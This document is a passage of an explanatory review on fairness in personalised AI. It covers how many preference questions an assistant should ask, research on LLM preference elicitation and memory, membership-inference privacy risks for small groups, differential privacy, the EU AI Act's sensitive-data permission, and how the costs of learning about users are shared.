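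The fall happens because each question always takes 1 from the user and leaves fewer guesses that could be right. With the mixed plan and no questions, about 6 users in a million get nothing. That rises to about 12 if the assistant asks one question and then hedges as well as possible, and to about 24 if it asks two and does the same. The number doubles because each question doubles the number of possible sets of answers, and for each set, one combination of the remaining preferences contradicts all the guesses. Someone who cares only about avoiding the worst outcome should therefore want the assistant to ask nothing and hedge.

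I would take this as an argument against extreme inequality aversion, at least for holidays, rather than a reason for assistants to stop asking. The mixed plan gives about nine users in ten a utility between 4 and 6, whereas asking one question gives about 85% of users at least 7. Most people would accept a small risk of a useless itinerary in exchange for a much better one.

### Ten kinds of sushi

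Park and colleagues also tried their approach on real preferences, using a survey in which 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi. They counted each person's top two as liked and the other eight as disliked. The system asked about the most informative kinds first and filled in the rest with the most likely answers. Each question reduced utility by 0.3 instead of 1, so utility was 10 − 0.3k − B.

Four questions gave the highest average. The best number was nine when γ was 5 and all ten when γ was 10. The best number didn't fall again, because questions took less away from what a person gets than in the main model. Someone who answers all ten still gets 7, while in the main model they would get 0.

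The result for the average is plausible, but the others seem inconsistent with the formula. Everyone likes exactly two kinds, so nine answers always reveal the tenth. Everybody should therefore get 7.3 with nine questions and 7 with ten, so no degree of inequality aversion could justify asking the tenth.

A system that asked nothing and assumed that everyone dislikes all ten kinds would do better still, scoring 8 for everybody because it would make exactly two mistakes about each person. The formula counts recognising a dislike as much as recognising a favourite, so a system can score well without helping anyone choose dinner. The test is therefore weak evidence that fairness calls for more questions in practice.

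### What the model takes for granted

Park and colleagues acknowledge that their two clusters are a drastic simplification, and that a real assistant won't know exactly how common each pattern is. If it underestimates the minority's size, it will ask too few questions. For example, if 15% of users belong to the minority but the assistant estimates 5%, it will ask nothing and average 8.5, when one question would have raised the average to 9.

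Language models seem to be overconfident when they guess people's preferences. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) describes an attempt to use such guesses in place of data on people's past choices. When the researchers asked the model for a plausible range for each quantity, the ranges were so narrow that the researchers had to widen them about 16-fold before a user's actual choices could correct the guesses.

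The model also assumes that a question costs everyone the same, although answering is much harder for some people than for others.

### Whom to ask

In the model, the assistant can't tell who is unusual until it has asked, so majority users have to answer a question that helps only the minority. A real assistant may be able to detect unusual tastes from the request itself.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 users belong to the minority, and each trip again has ten choices and no departures from the pattern. In their requests, 30 people in the minority and 95 in the majority mention trains. Of these 125 people, 24% belong to the minority, well above the 10% threshold, so the assistant should ask them the question. Only 2.3% of the other 875 belong to the minority, so it should not ask them. The average is then about 9.7, compared with 9.5 if it asks nobody and 9 if it asks everybody.

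This is efficient, but 20 minority users still get nothing because their requests look ordinary. An assistant has the hardest time finding people who have unusual wishes but show no sign of them.

Who the user is seems to be an unreliable sign of how many questions an assistant should ask. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compares several cues from which a language model can learn about a user's gender or ethnicity, including a name, an explicit statement and a history of earlier conversations. The cues changed the results on most of the datasets, and sometimes one cue improved them while another cue to the same characteristic made them worse. Results for non-binary people also differed from those for men and women.

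A user's words and actions may be more useful. In *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Pang and Kawahara (2025) used 1,300 emotional support conversations in which people rated how helpful the replies were. They trained two models and assigned each person to whichever model better predicted that person's conversations. Then they retrained each model on the conversations of the people assigned to it and repeated the process, so nobody had to label the groups. For minority users, the accuracy of predicted ratings rose from 0.37 to 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1 that counts both missed cases and false alarms.

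This result is less impressive than it sounds, because "minority" here means people who often gave low ratings. The system became much better at predicting their low ratings (from 0.29 to 0.80) and slightly worse at predicting their high ones (from 0.53 to 0.46). An assistant might be able to use these predictions to decide whom to question, but not to learn what those people want.

### How well assistants ask

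The assistant in the model asks useful questions and uses the answers well, but real assistants often do neither. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 language models on simulated users with unstated preferences about how the model should explain its answers. The models could ask up to five questions but asked only about 1.5 on average. In 61 of 210 combinations of model and task, the resulting answers suited the user less well than those the same model gave without trying to personalise.

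Personalising also made the models less accurate. They got 65% of the underlying problems right when they ignored preferences and 60% when they asked about them. When the researchers told the models the preferences, the figure was 62%, so most of the loss came from trying to satisfy the user rather than from the conversation. Park and colleagues' formula has no term for this loss of accuracy.

The difficulty of uncovering a preference depends heavily on the subject. Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* that models' success rates ranged from 32% to 98%. With three hidden preferences, the models succeeded about 90% of the time on medical questions, but only 20% to 50% of the time on shopping. In one case, a user who avoids spicy food asked for restaurants in Mumbai. One model started with general questions and asked about dietary restrictions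 in its third. Another started with regional dishes and festivals, and didn't ask about dietary restrictions until its fifth question.

GPT-4o-mini's success at summarising patents rose from 64% to 100% when the simulated users could comment on a draft summary instead of only answering questions. Tsaknakis and colleagues doubt that real people would put in this much effort. But reacting to a draft is often easier than describing one's tastes, and a traveller who dislikes cathedrals will probably object to a draft itinerary with three days of them without being asked.

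These were small models from 2024, and newer ones can learn to ask much better questions. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, training improved performance by 38 to 58 percentage points. But the trained models still stopped asking too soon when the researchers didn't fix the number of questions. With patient users, they collected about two to five fewer answers than when the researchers set that number to match the number of missing details.

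Asking more often isn't necessarily better. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 asked for clarification in 52% of its sessions on a set of workplace tasks and succeeded in 3% of them. Claude asked far less often and succeeded in 11%. The two models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that asking questions does harm, but it is a reason not to judge an assistant by how many it asks.

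The choice of questions can favour typical users. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one assistant by rewarding it when its final answer suited the user. It learned to ask a fixed list of questions that worked tolerably on average. In one medical task, it asked eight users with entirely different preferences the same first three questions, none of which concerned anything any of them cared about.

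One method first learns which preferences tend to go together, then uses each answer to choose the next question. For example, it asks whether a user wants a conversational tone, then asks about humour if the answer is yes, or about formal definitions if it is no.

Bose and colleagues scored answers on a scale from 0, for a generic answer, to 100, for one written with full knowledge of the user's preferences. Assuming that everyone had the population's average preferences scored between 72 and 82, depending on the subject. Asking five well-chosen questions raised this to between 77 and 87, an average gain of only about 4 to 6 points. The assistant with the fixed list scored between 55 and 76, so asking five bad questions was often worse than asking none. Unusual users may gain much more than the average from good questions, because they have the most to lose from the assumption that they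 are typical.

### Remembering instead of asking

An assistant that remembers its users can ask them less, but it has to recognise when a memory doesn't apply. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to help them sleep. An assistant that relies on the stored preference may recommend fast tracks.

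Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, asked people to choose between replies in 500 conversations. When something in the conversation cast doubt on a preference the user had stated earlier, people chose a reply that still acted on that preference only 8.5% of the time. Most other choices were split almost evenly between asking for more information, checking whether the preference still held, and hedging. People therefore seem to like a hedged answer about as much as a question, which gives some support to Park and colleagues' mixed plans.

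Current models rarely behave this way. Dey and colleagues tested eight, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7, and in these doubtful cases 59% of their replies mainly acted on the old preference. The models picked a suitable reply 82% of the time when given several to choose from, but wrote one only 37% of the time. More detailed instructions didn't reliably fix this, although further training helped.

Memory can also widen the gap between groups. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, gave 15 models the same emotional scenarios along with different user profiles. Several of the stronger models interpreted the emotions more accurately when the profile described someone socially advantaged. The scenarios didn't depend on who the user was, so the profiles could only mislead the models.

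Most of these studies relied on simulated users or ready-made conversations. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 992 people talked to an assistant about their relationships on five consecutive days. One version used earlier conversations, another used a long questionnaire participants had filled in beforehand, and a third had no information about them. Repeated use affected how useful and competent people found the assistant more than personalisation did.

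The questionnaire took a median of 26 minutes, which is a long time for so little gain. The trial measured people's impressions, though, not whether the advice suited them. It also excluded 82 people who had skipped too many questions or whose answers barely varied, so it can't show how well such an assistant would serve people who don't like filling in forms.

### Learning from choices people have already made

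Some of the error on unusual users comes from failing to learn from information the developer already has. To train an assistant, developers often use a reward model, which predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, measured how often such models were right about users with common and uncommon preferences in two datasets:

| Reward model | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
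|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Personalised | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Personalised, with extra weight on minority users | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

On the DSP data, the standard model was right less than half the time for minority users, because it kept choosing the answers that the majority likes. An assistant trained on its predictions would learn to give minority users answers they don't want.

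PAFO starts with a personalised model and trains a specialist for each group. It then trains a single model to match the right specialist for each user. The developer needs to know each user's group during training, but not afterwards.

Most of the improvement over the standard model came from ordinary personalisation, and PAFO added about 5 points for minority users. But two other personalisation methods were less accurate than the standard model for minority users in the PersonalLLM data, and one of them was right only 34% of the time.

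Accuracy for minority users could also improve further, since a specialist trained for them was right about them 87% of the time in PersonalLLM and 83% in DSP. But it was right about the majority only 49% of the time in DSP, so a developer couldn't use it for everyone.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* argues that personalisation can help people with minority preferences without making the service worse for anyone else. PAFO comes close to this, since majority accuracy rose in one dataset and barely changed in the other. In Park and colleagues' model, every question leaves majority users at least slightly worse off, so a developer should first make better use of what people have already said and chosen. That won't help first-time users, who have no history to learn from.

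## What learning more exposes, and what the law allows

An assistant can serve a first-time user well only if she tells it something about herself. Whoever holds that information could also use it against her. The people who have the most to gain from sharing it often face the greatest risk. D'Ignazio and Klein (2020) call this double bind the paradox of exposure in *Data Feminism*.

### The paradox of exposure

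Suppose a clinic wants to know whether its undocumented patients wait longer for treatment. It can't find out, or ask for money to fix the problem, unless it records which patients are undocumented. But doing so creates a list that the immigration police would want.

In a News Is Out article (2024), D'Ignazio notes that the US government used census data to intern people of Japanese descent in the 1940s. People answered the 1940 census before the United States entered the war, so they could hardly have considered this risk. D'Ignazio also explains why people might still want to be counted: those who control resources expect to see data, and they can ignore a problem that nobody has measured. Another person in the article replies that groups who prove they exist often don't get the resources anyway. So people are exposed as soon as someone collects their data, whether or not others later decide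 to use it to help them.

In *Data Feminism for AI*, Klein and D'Ignazio (2024) propose consent as a possible new principle for AI research. Consent gives people a say over the uses of their data that they can foresee, but it doesn't help much with uses they can't. One person's consent can also expose someone else. If 50 members of a small community share their medical records, an insurer might learn enough to raise prices for the whole community, including the people who refused to share theirs.

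These are objections about harm. Unlike the argument from opacity respect, they would lose their force if the data were perfectly safe.

### Seen, unseen and mis-seen

*Being “Seen” Versus “Mis-Seen”* (Xiang, 2022) argues that staying out of the data altogether is not the safest option for a vulnerable group, at least in computer vision. A system "sees" people when it has access to images of them, and "mis-sees" them when it gets them wrong. People missing from the training data are unseen in one sense, but others can still use the system on them, and it will probably make more mistakes.

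In 2019, US police arrested Nijeer Parks, a Black man, because of a faulty facial recognition match. He spent ten days in jail and paid nearly $5,000 for his defence before the case was dismissed for lack of evidence. Better training data might not have prevented this mistake, and Xiang accepts that banning police use of facial recognition is a reasonable response. But a ban is less attractive for other technology, such as the software that detects pedestrians for a self-driving car. A wheelchair user can't avoid crossing roads, and she is in more danger if the developer trained the software without pictures of wheelchair users.

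Attempts to fix the problem have caused others. IBM researchers built a dataset called Diversity in Faces from photos on Flickr to reduce bias in facial recognition. The photos' licences covered copyright, but the people pictured hadn't agreed to this use. Some sued Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which had used the dataset to make their models fairer. IBM later gave up its facial recognition programme, partly because of the controversy.

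The developers of another dataset, FairFace, paid online workers to guess the race, gender and age of the people in its photos. If no two workers agreed, the developers threw the photo away. Xiang points out that this could remove multiracial, transgender and non-binary people in particular, so a project meant to include people who are underrepresented in data may have excluded some of those who are hardest for AI systems to classify.

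Xiang's most useful suggestion is to separate the images developers use to build a system from those the system uses in operation. Training photos teach the system what faces look like in general. In operation, it compares a new face with a reference set of known faces, and most of the danger of surveillance comes from being in that set. For example, a phone maker could train its face lock on photos of willing strangers and store the owner's face only on her own phone.

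In speech recognition, too, most of the exposure falls on the volunteers who make the recordings. Their exposure depends on whether anyone can extract their data from the finished system or use the original recordings for something else.

### Finding out who was in the training data

Membership inference means working out whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. It is possible because models often make smaller errors on examples they were trained on than on new ones. In a simple attack, someone who already has a person's record runs the model on it and guesses that the record was in the training data if the error is below a chosen cut-off.

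Showing that a record was in a model's training data can reveal a secret even when the attacker already has the record. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with HIV, anyone who can show that a neighbour's record was in the training data learns that the neighbour has HIV.

Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested whether making a model fairer makes such attacks easier. They generated 2,500 artificial records, with 20% of them in a minority group, and used half for training. They then trained neural networks with and without a constraint that error rates be nearly equal across groups, and repeated the process 30 times. The table shows how often an attack was right, where guessing would be right 50% of the time:

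| Subgroup | Approximate number of records | Attack on ordinary model | Attack on constrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority, negative outcome | 50 | 61.8% | 69.2% |
| Minority, positive outcome | 450 | 52.4% | 52.5% |
| Majority, negative outcome | 1,000 | 52.8% | 53.4% |
| Majority, positive outcome | 1,000 | 52.2% | 51.6% |

The constraint raised the risk substantially for the smallest subgroup and barely changed it for the others. For one record, the attack's success rate rose from 63% to 93%.

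According to Chang and Shokri, the constrained model memorised the smallest subgroup instead of learning a general pattern. Its accuracy on that subgroup's training records rose from 50% to 79%. The largest difference in error rates between groups fell from 0.37 to 0.001 on the training data, but only from 0.43 to 0.28 on new records. A developer might think such a model had nearly eliminated unfairness, when it had mostly memorised about 25 people and made them easier to identify.

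The first column of results is weaker evidence that small groups are easier to attack in general. Chang and Shokri used whichever cut-off best separated the training records from the others in each subgroup, which an attacker could do only by already knowing which records were in the training data. With about 25 training records and 25 others, choosing the best cut-off separately in every run would give an average accuracy of about 58% even if the model leaked no information. For a subgroup of 1,000, it would give about 52%. The ordinary model's results are not much higher than these figures.

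The evidence for the constraint's effect is more convincing, because it also appeared in an attack that used a single cut-off for everybody, which is much less likely to benefit from this kind of luck. That attack's accuracy on the smallest subgroup rose from 52.9% to 60.8%.

Newer work suggests that making a model fairer doesn't always increase the privacy risk. Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, tested five ways of making models fairer on six widely used datasets. Some changed the training data, for example by giving certain records more weight. Others changed the training itself or adjusted the finished model's predictions. They found that the risk depended on the type of model, the size of the group and the method.

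Their main attack is also more sophisticated. It trains extra models with and without a record, then checks which set's confidence about that record is closer to the real model's. They report that the differences between groups were stable over 20 runs and that two simpler attacks gave consistent results. But at least one of those attacks also picks the cut-off that works best on the people under attack. Repeating it 20 times reduces random variation but doesn't remove the advantage that picking the cut-off this way gives on small groups.

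*Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) finds that different attacks identify different people, and suggests that each may favour certain groups. So a developer that tries only one attack could be wrong about which group is most exposed.

These results are partly reassuring for someone who thinks fairness requires more data. If memorisation is the problem, 2,500 records from a small group should be safer for each contributor than 25, because the model would rely less on any one record. But more people would have to take the remaining risk, and a developer that can't find more contributors may do better to leave some of the error gap than to close it using only the 25 records it has.

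### Protecting people with random error

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about whether a person's record is in a dataset. For every possible result, it requires that

P(result with her record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without her record)

and the same with the two sides exchanged. The number ε sets the strength of the protection, with smaller values protecting people more.

A standard way to publish a count is to add random error with an average size of 1/ε. If ε is 0.1, the error averages 10, and including someone's record makes any given result at most about 10.5% more likely. An average error of 10 is 0.1% of the count for a group of 10,000 people, but 20% for a group of 50.

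The size of the error doesn't depend on the size of the group, because the error is meant to hide one person, who changes either count by 1. Reducing the small group's distortion to 0.1% would require an average error of 0.05, which means an ε of 20. That would give almost no protection, because some results could be about 485 million times more likely with a person's record than without it.

This makes it difficult to check whether a system works for small groups. Suppose a hospital's software is wrong for 20% of patients in both groups, which is 2,000 mistakes in the large group and 10 in the small one. If the published number of mistakes is off by 10, the error rate would appear to be 19.9% or 20.1% for the large group, but 0% or 40% for the small one. The hospital could combine several years of data, or it could let an outsider see the exact numbers, though patients would then have to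 trust the outsider.

Developers can also train a model with differential privacy. The usual method limits how much any one person's record can change the model at each training step, then adds random noise. The model can still learn a pattern that appears in thousands of records, but it may not learn one that appears in 20. Chang and Shokri cite a 2019 finding by Bagdasaryan and colleagues that differentially private training reduces accuracy more for underrepresented groups than for others.

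Suleymanov and colleagues got similar results. Differential privacy reliably made attacks less successful, but while accuracy stayed acceptable for some groups, the models did little better than guess for others, often underrepresented ones. They also cite work showing that combining privacy with training designed to protect the worst-served group can sometimes reduce the differences between groups. So differential privacy doesn't always make a model much less accurate for small groups, but developers should allow for the possibility.

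Differential privacy also doesn't protect a group from people who want to harm the group as a whole. A government can find the neighbourhoods where a minority lives without knowing anyone's name, because a count of 10,000 that is off by 10 is accurate enough for that purpose.

### Data minimisation and sensitive data

The European Union has some of the most detailed rules on when an organisation may collect data to make AI fairer. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose, a principle called data minimisation.

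A lender that can't tell which applicants will repay could argue that its data isn't adequate, so the law doesn't simply require it to collect as little as possible. But the lender has to show that it needs each additional fact. It would be hard to call Ben's bank transactions necessary, for example, if the lender would refuse him whatever they showed. In this respect the law is close to the economical view, although a fact can have some value to a lender without being necessary.

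The GDPR has stricter rules for special categories of data, which include ethnic origin, health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Organisations may process such data only if an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a substantial public interest recognised in law. This makes it harder for a developer to check whether its system works worse for an ethnic minority, since it usually has to know who belongs to the minority.

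The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, partly addressed this problem by allowing providers of high-risk AI systems to process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A provider is an organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and offers or uses it under its own name. High-risk systems include those that assess people for jobs or loans.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to all AI systems and models. The official explanation is that bias can also arise from how a deployer uses a system, and in systems that don't count as high-risk, such as some tools for assessing applications for public permits.

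The European Commission had proposed to require only that the processing be "necessary". In January 2026, EU data protection authorities recommended keeping the "strictly necessary" standard, the National Law Review reported. Lawmakers restored the stricter wording, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), and the change took effect on July 27, 2026.

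An organisation that uses Article 4a has to meet all of these conditions:

- It can't deal with the bias effectively by using other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
- It limits re-use of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including replacing names with codes.
- It lets only authorised people see the data, and documents their access.
- It doesn't send the data to other parties or let them access it.
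- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- It records why it needed the data and why other data wouldn't have worked.

These conditions address many of the dangers described above, but they also restrict some good ways of learning about small groups. Hospitals that each have only a few Black patients couldn't rely on Article 4a to pool records labelled by ethnicity, because the conditions forbid sharing them. The ban on sharing may also make it harder to use an outside auditor. A developer that deletes its data and later updates its model may have to ask people for the same facts again.

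Organisations that use this permission must still comply with the GDPR. The amended text of the AI Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) preserves the GDPR's other rules, and the Omnibus doesn't amend the GDPR.

### Whether guesses can replace the data

The first condition raises the question of whether a developer could guess people's ethnicity or use artificial records instead of asking. In *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied*, Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025) tested guessing on the records of more than 5 million US patients from over 1,000 primary care practices.

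Gosciak and colleagues studied delays in recording patients' race. Practices often record it only after several visits, and the delays are longer for some groups than for others. This can distort a comparison between groups even if the practice eventually has complete data. Suppose a practice has 100 Black patients, 30 of whom have uncontrolled high blood pressure. It has so far recorded the race of 50, mostly those who visit often, and 20 of them have the condition. A check at this point would give a rate of 40% instead of the true 30%. The researchers found that errors of 10 percentage points or more were not uncommon in individual practices.

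They then filled in the missing entries with a common method that infers race from a person's names and address. The method was fairly accurate about individuals, but didn't significantly reduce the errors in the comparisons across all the outcomes they studied, possibly because the patients it misclassifies differ from those it classifies correctly. If a method usually misclassifies Black patients who live in mostly white neighbourhoods, for example, its results will misrepresent Black patients' health.

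Synthetic data can fail in a similar way. Suleymanov and colleagues cite research in which private synthetic data preserved overall accuracy but often made results less fair for minorities. An organisation might therefore be able to show that it needs real data, but it would have to test the alternatives on its own system. Guessing someone's ethnicity doesn't clearly avoid the legal problem either, since the guess may itself count as sensitive data.

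Asking people directly seems better, but they may not want to answer. Gosciak and colleagues say data may be delayed because patients hesitate to share it or staff don't ask. A practice could ask at the first visit and explain why it wants to know, so that it gets the data sooner without collecting anything new.

### Permitted, required or forbidden

Article 4a permits organisations to process sensitive data, but it doesn't oblige them to look for bias. It explicitly creates no such obligation for deployers or for providers of systems that aren't high-risk. Article 10 of the AI Act, however, requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce it. They must also use sufficiently representative data.

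The permission already applies, but the Omnibus postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

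A bank that builds its own credit model will have to check it for bias, and may record applicants' ethnicity for that check if the check is impossible without it. But Article 4a doesn't allow the bank to read two years of an applicant's transactions to make a better decision about her. The bank would need another legal basis for that, and might need her explicit consent if the transactions revealed payments to a therapist.

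The developer of an ordinary speech recogniser may check whether the system works worse for an ethnic minority, but Article 4a doesn't require this. The developer can also record willing speakers with unusual accents, as long as it follows the GDPR's usual rules. The traveller's love of tram depots isn't sensitive data, so an assistant can ask him about it. Reading all his email to find out would be much harder to justify as necessary.

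Even where the law requires a search for bias, it doesn't specify how thorough the search must be. Ceccon and colleagues complain that the rules leave the method completely undefined. A provider might satisfy them by testing a few large ethnic groups and never look at a group of 50 people. More data about a group doesn't always narrow the error gap, so a provider that found a gap couldn't assume that collecting more sensitive data was strictly necessary to correct it.

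The permission may still change what companies do. Xiang reports that legal and compliance teams often stop colleagues from collecting sensitive data to test for bias. UK guidance encouraged companies to collect such data, but Xiang found in 2022 that US privacy law offered no comparable help. In the EU, a company's lawyers can now cite a specific rule that allows the test. This also weakens the excuse that the information wasn't reasonably available, although companies that prefer not to know about bias can often still decline to test for it.

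## Who carries the burden, and whether they gain from it

A company that uses the EU's permission to test its system on ethnic minorities still has to get the data from members of those minorities. It needs about as many people from a small group as from a large one, because the precision of an estimate depends on sample size and hardly at all on group size. If it needs 1,000 people from each group, a member of a group of 1,000,000 has a 0.1% chance of being asked, while a member of a group of 10,000 has a 10% chance.

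(A survey of the smaller group could in fact manage with about 910 people, because the sample covers so much of the group. That doesn't change the picture.)

If the company asked 0.1% of each group, it would hear from only 10 people in the smaller one. For a system that is wrong about 20% of people, the margin of error would be about 25 percentage points for that group, compared with 2.5 for the larger one. To know both groups equally well, the company would have to ask a much larger share of the smaller group. If each person asked gives two hours, the time averages about 7 seconds per member of the large group and 12 minutes per member of the small one.

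The difference grows when every developer asks separately. If 20 developers each draw their own random sample, a member of the large group has a 2% chance of getting at least one request, while a member of the small group has an 88% chance and gets two requests on average. If only a quarter of people agree, each developer has to approach 4,000 members of the small group, and the average rises to eight. If all 20 developers shared a single collection, they would need to approach each person at most once.

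The burden is so uneven because the aim is equal accuracy. A developer that followed Rolf and colleagues' rule for minimizing average error would ask much less of small groups.

### Explaining one's life to strangers

Reading sentences into a phone takes little more than time, but explaining one's life to people who don't share it can be much harder. Berenstain (2016), in *Epistemic Exploitation*, uses the title phrase for cases where privileged people compel marginalised people to explain the oppression they face. She argues that this work is usually unpaid and often distressing, and that it takes time from things the person would rather do.

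Requests to explain can also be hard to refuse. In one of Berenstain's examples, a white stranger touches the hair of Amina, a Black woman, who tells her not to. Amina's white acquaintance Ben then asks why she was so rude. Amina can do the tiring work of explaining, though Ben may not believe her, or she can decline and risk him seeing her as an angry Black woman.

Berenstain thinks the exchange can be exploitative even if Ben learns from it and becomes an ally, because Amina still gives up her time and he gets the credit for improving himself. But Berenstain accepts that people can freely choose to do this explaining. By her definition, then, a developer doesn't exploit people who volunteer for the work, are paid for it and could easily have said no. It comes much closer to exploitation if it turns to its few Muslim employees whenever its chatbot gives an offensive answer about Islam. That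 work is outside their jobs, and refusing it may make them look unhelpful.

Pierre, Crooks and colleagues (2021), in *Getting Ourselves Together*, apply this criticism to their own research with community groups. That research used participatory design, in which researchers and members of the public develop a tool or a dataset together. They call what such projects demand of communities an "epistemic burden" and describe three forms of it: the work diverts people's energy into educating outsiders, the outsiders dismiss what they hear, and the outsiders then get the recognition.

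Their first case began in 2014, when several of them were at the University of California, Los Angeles. They found that official records of killings by police were incomplete and inconsistent, and invited the public to help make sense of them. More than 50 people came. The researchers learned that local groups were already collecting accounts of police violence door to door. Two of the groups had no interest in better official data, because they wanted to abolish the police rather than reform them. The researchers now think they drew attention away from the groups' own work by treating official data as the solution.

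The second case comes from a 2020 interview with an organiser at a youth group that had taken part in the earlier project. Volunteers and bereaved families had built a database of police killings. The organiser said that academics and journalists used it without crediting the group, and that academics won grants for similar work. Pierre and colleagues add that researchers tend to return to the same communities, which get tired of them. If so, the calculation with 20 developers is too optimistic, because it spreads their requests evenly over the group.

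Two cases can't show how common these problems are, and Pierre and colleagues don't want researchers to abandon participatory work. But their experience suggests that developers should find out whether people want a system to work better on them before asking for their help. A community that objects to police use of facial recognition may not want to supply photos that would make the technology more accurate.

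### Learning by trial and error

Some systems learn about people by trying things out on them. A navigation app, for example, can find out how long an unfamiliar route takes by sending a driver along it. The system learns the result of the option it picked, but not what the others would have produced. Computer scientists call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits, because a gambler learns what a machine pays only by playing it.

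It therefore has to choose between exploiting what it knows, by picking the option that looks best, and exploring, by picking another option to learn more about it. (This sense of "exploit" is unrelated to Berenstain's.) The loss from exploring is called regret, which is the difference between what people would have got if it had picked the best option every time and what they got.

A common method gives each option an optimistic score. With its one adjustable setting at 2, the version in Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2018), in *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding*, is:

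score = average result so far + √(ln(t + 1) / N)

Here t is the number of rounds so far and N is the number of times the system has tried the option. Suppose a hospital has treated 1,000 patients. It gave 900 of them treatment X, and 60% recovered. It gave the other 100 treatment Y, and 50% recovered. The score is 0.60 + 0.09 = 0.69 for X and 0.50 + 0.26 = 0.76 for Y. The next patient gets Y, although its recovery rate so far is lower, because the hospital knows less about it. She takes the risk of getting a worse treatment, while later patients get most of the benefit from what the hospital learns.

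The presence of a majority can change which risks a minority takes. In *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018) imagine a navigation system that sends drivers over one of two bridges. Of 10,000 drivers, 9,500 are in the majority and can reach only the top bridge. Of the 500 in the minority, about 475 can reach only the bottom bridge, and 25 can reach either.

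If the system serves everyone, it quickly learns a lot about the top bridge, so it sends the 25 over the bottom one to learn more. If it serves only the minority, it knows the bottom bridge better and sends the 25 over the top. The majority's presence therefore hurts these drivers when the top bridge is faster and helps them when the bottom one is. Raghavan and colleagues prove that no method can reliably achieve the better of the two results, because the bridges are too similar to tell apart in time.

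That similarity also keeps the harm small. With 10,000 drivers, the bridges differ by 0.01 on a scale where the better one is worth 0.5, so the 25 drivers can lose at most 0.25 in total. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, object that the example depends on setting the number of drivers in advance. They are right that if the difference between the bridges stays the same as more drivers arrive, the majority can only help in the long run, but this doesn't compensate the drivers who came early.

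Raghavan and colleagues also find that the problem almost disappears when people's circumstances vary enough. A system can then learn what it needs from the ordinary variation among its users, without deliberately giving anyone an option that looks worse. Their proof assumes that an option with given features is equally good for both groups. That assumption may fail for a minority that responds differently to a drug, and a hospital is likely to know such a group poorly.

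People can also learn from experiments on others. Jung and colleagues compare someone who explores alone with a free rider who watches. The explorer's regret grows in proportion to the logarithm of time, while the free rider's never exceeds a fixed amount. Diners who read restaurant reviews are free riders in this sense, because they can learn which restaurants are bad without eating there.

When people's tastes differ, Jung and colleagues prove this only for a free rider whose tastes are roughly a mixture of other people's. A diner who cares about noise and décor can learn from reviewers who care about one or the other. But if she needs a menu in Braille and no reviewer has paid attention to that, she has to visit the restaurants herself. The people a system knows least are therefore likely to gain the least from experiments on everyone else, and to undergo more experiments themselves.

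### Dividing the cost of exploring

Even when two groups could learn from each other, keeping the total loss from learning as low as possible may put the whole burden on one of them. In Baek and Farias's simplest example, both groups can try an option of unknown value, such as a new drug that turns out to be worthless. The best existing treatment is worth 0.5 to a patient in group A and 0.7 to a patient in group B, so each patient who tries the drug instead loses that amount. A hospital that wants the smallest total loss will therefore test the drug only on group A.

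The costs grow with the logarithm of the number of patients. Baek and Farias's formulas give the following long-run costs, as multiples of that logarithm:

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 4.00 | 2.86 | 6.86 |
| Lowest total cost | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Nash bargaining | 2.98 | 1.43 | 4.41 |

When total loss is minimised, group A gains nothing from sharing what it learns, while group B learns without any loss. Baek and Farias prove that in their basic model, whenever one group's best option is worse than every other group's, any method that minimises total loss leaves that group no better off than learning alone would.

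One proposal is to divide the burden by Nash bargaining, a rule from economics that maximises the product of the groups' gains. A group's gain is how much smaller its burden is than if it learned alone. Group A gains 1.02 and group B gains 1.43, which in this example is half of the most each could gain without leaving the other worse off than on its own. The total burden is about 10% above the minimum in the long run, but was only 4.7% above it in a simulation with 3,000 rounds.

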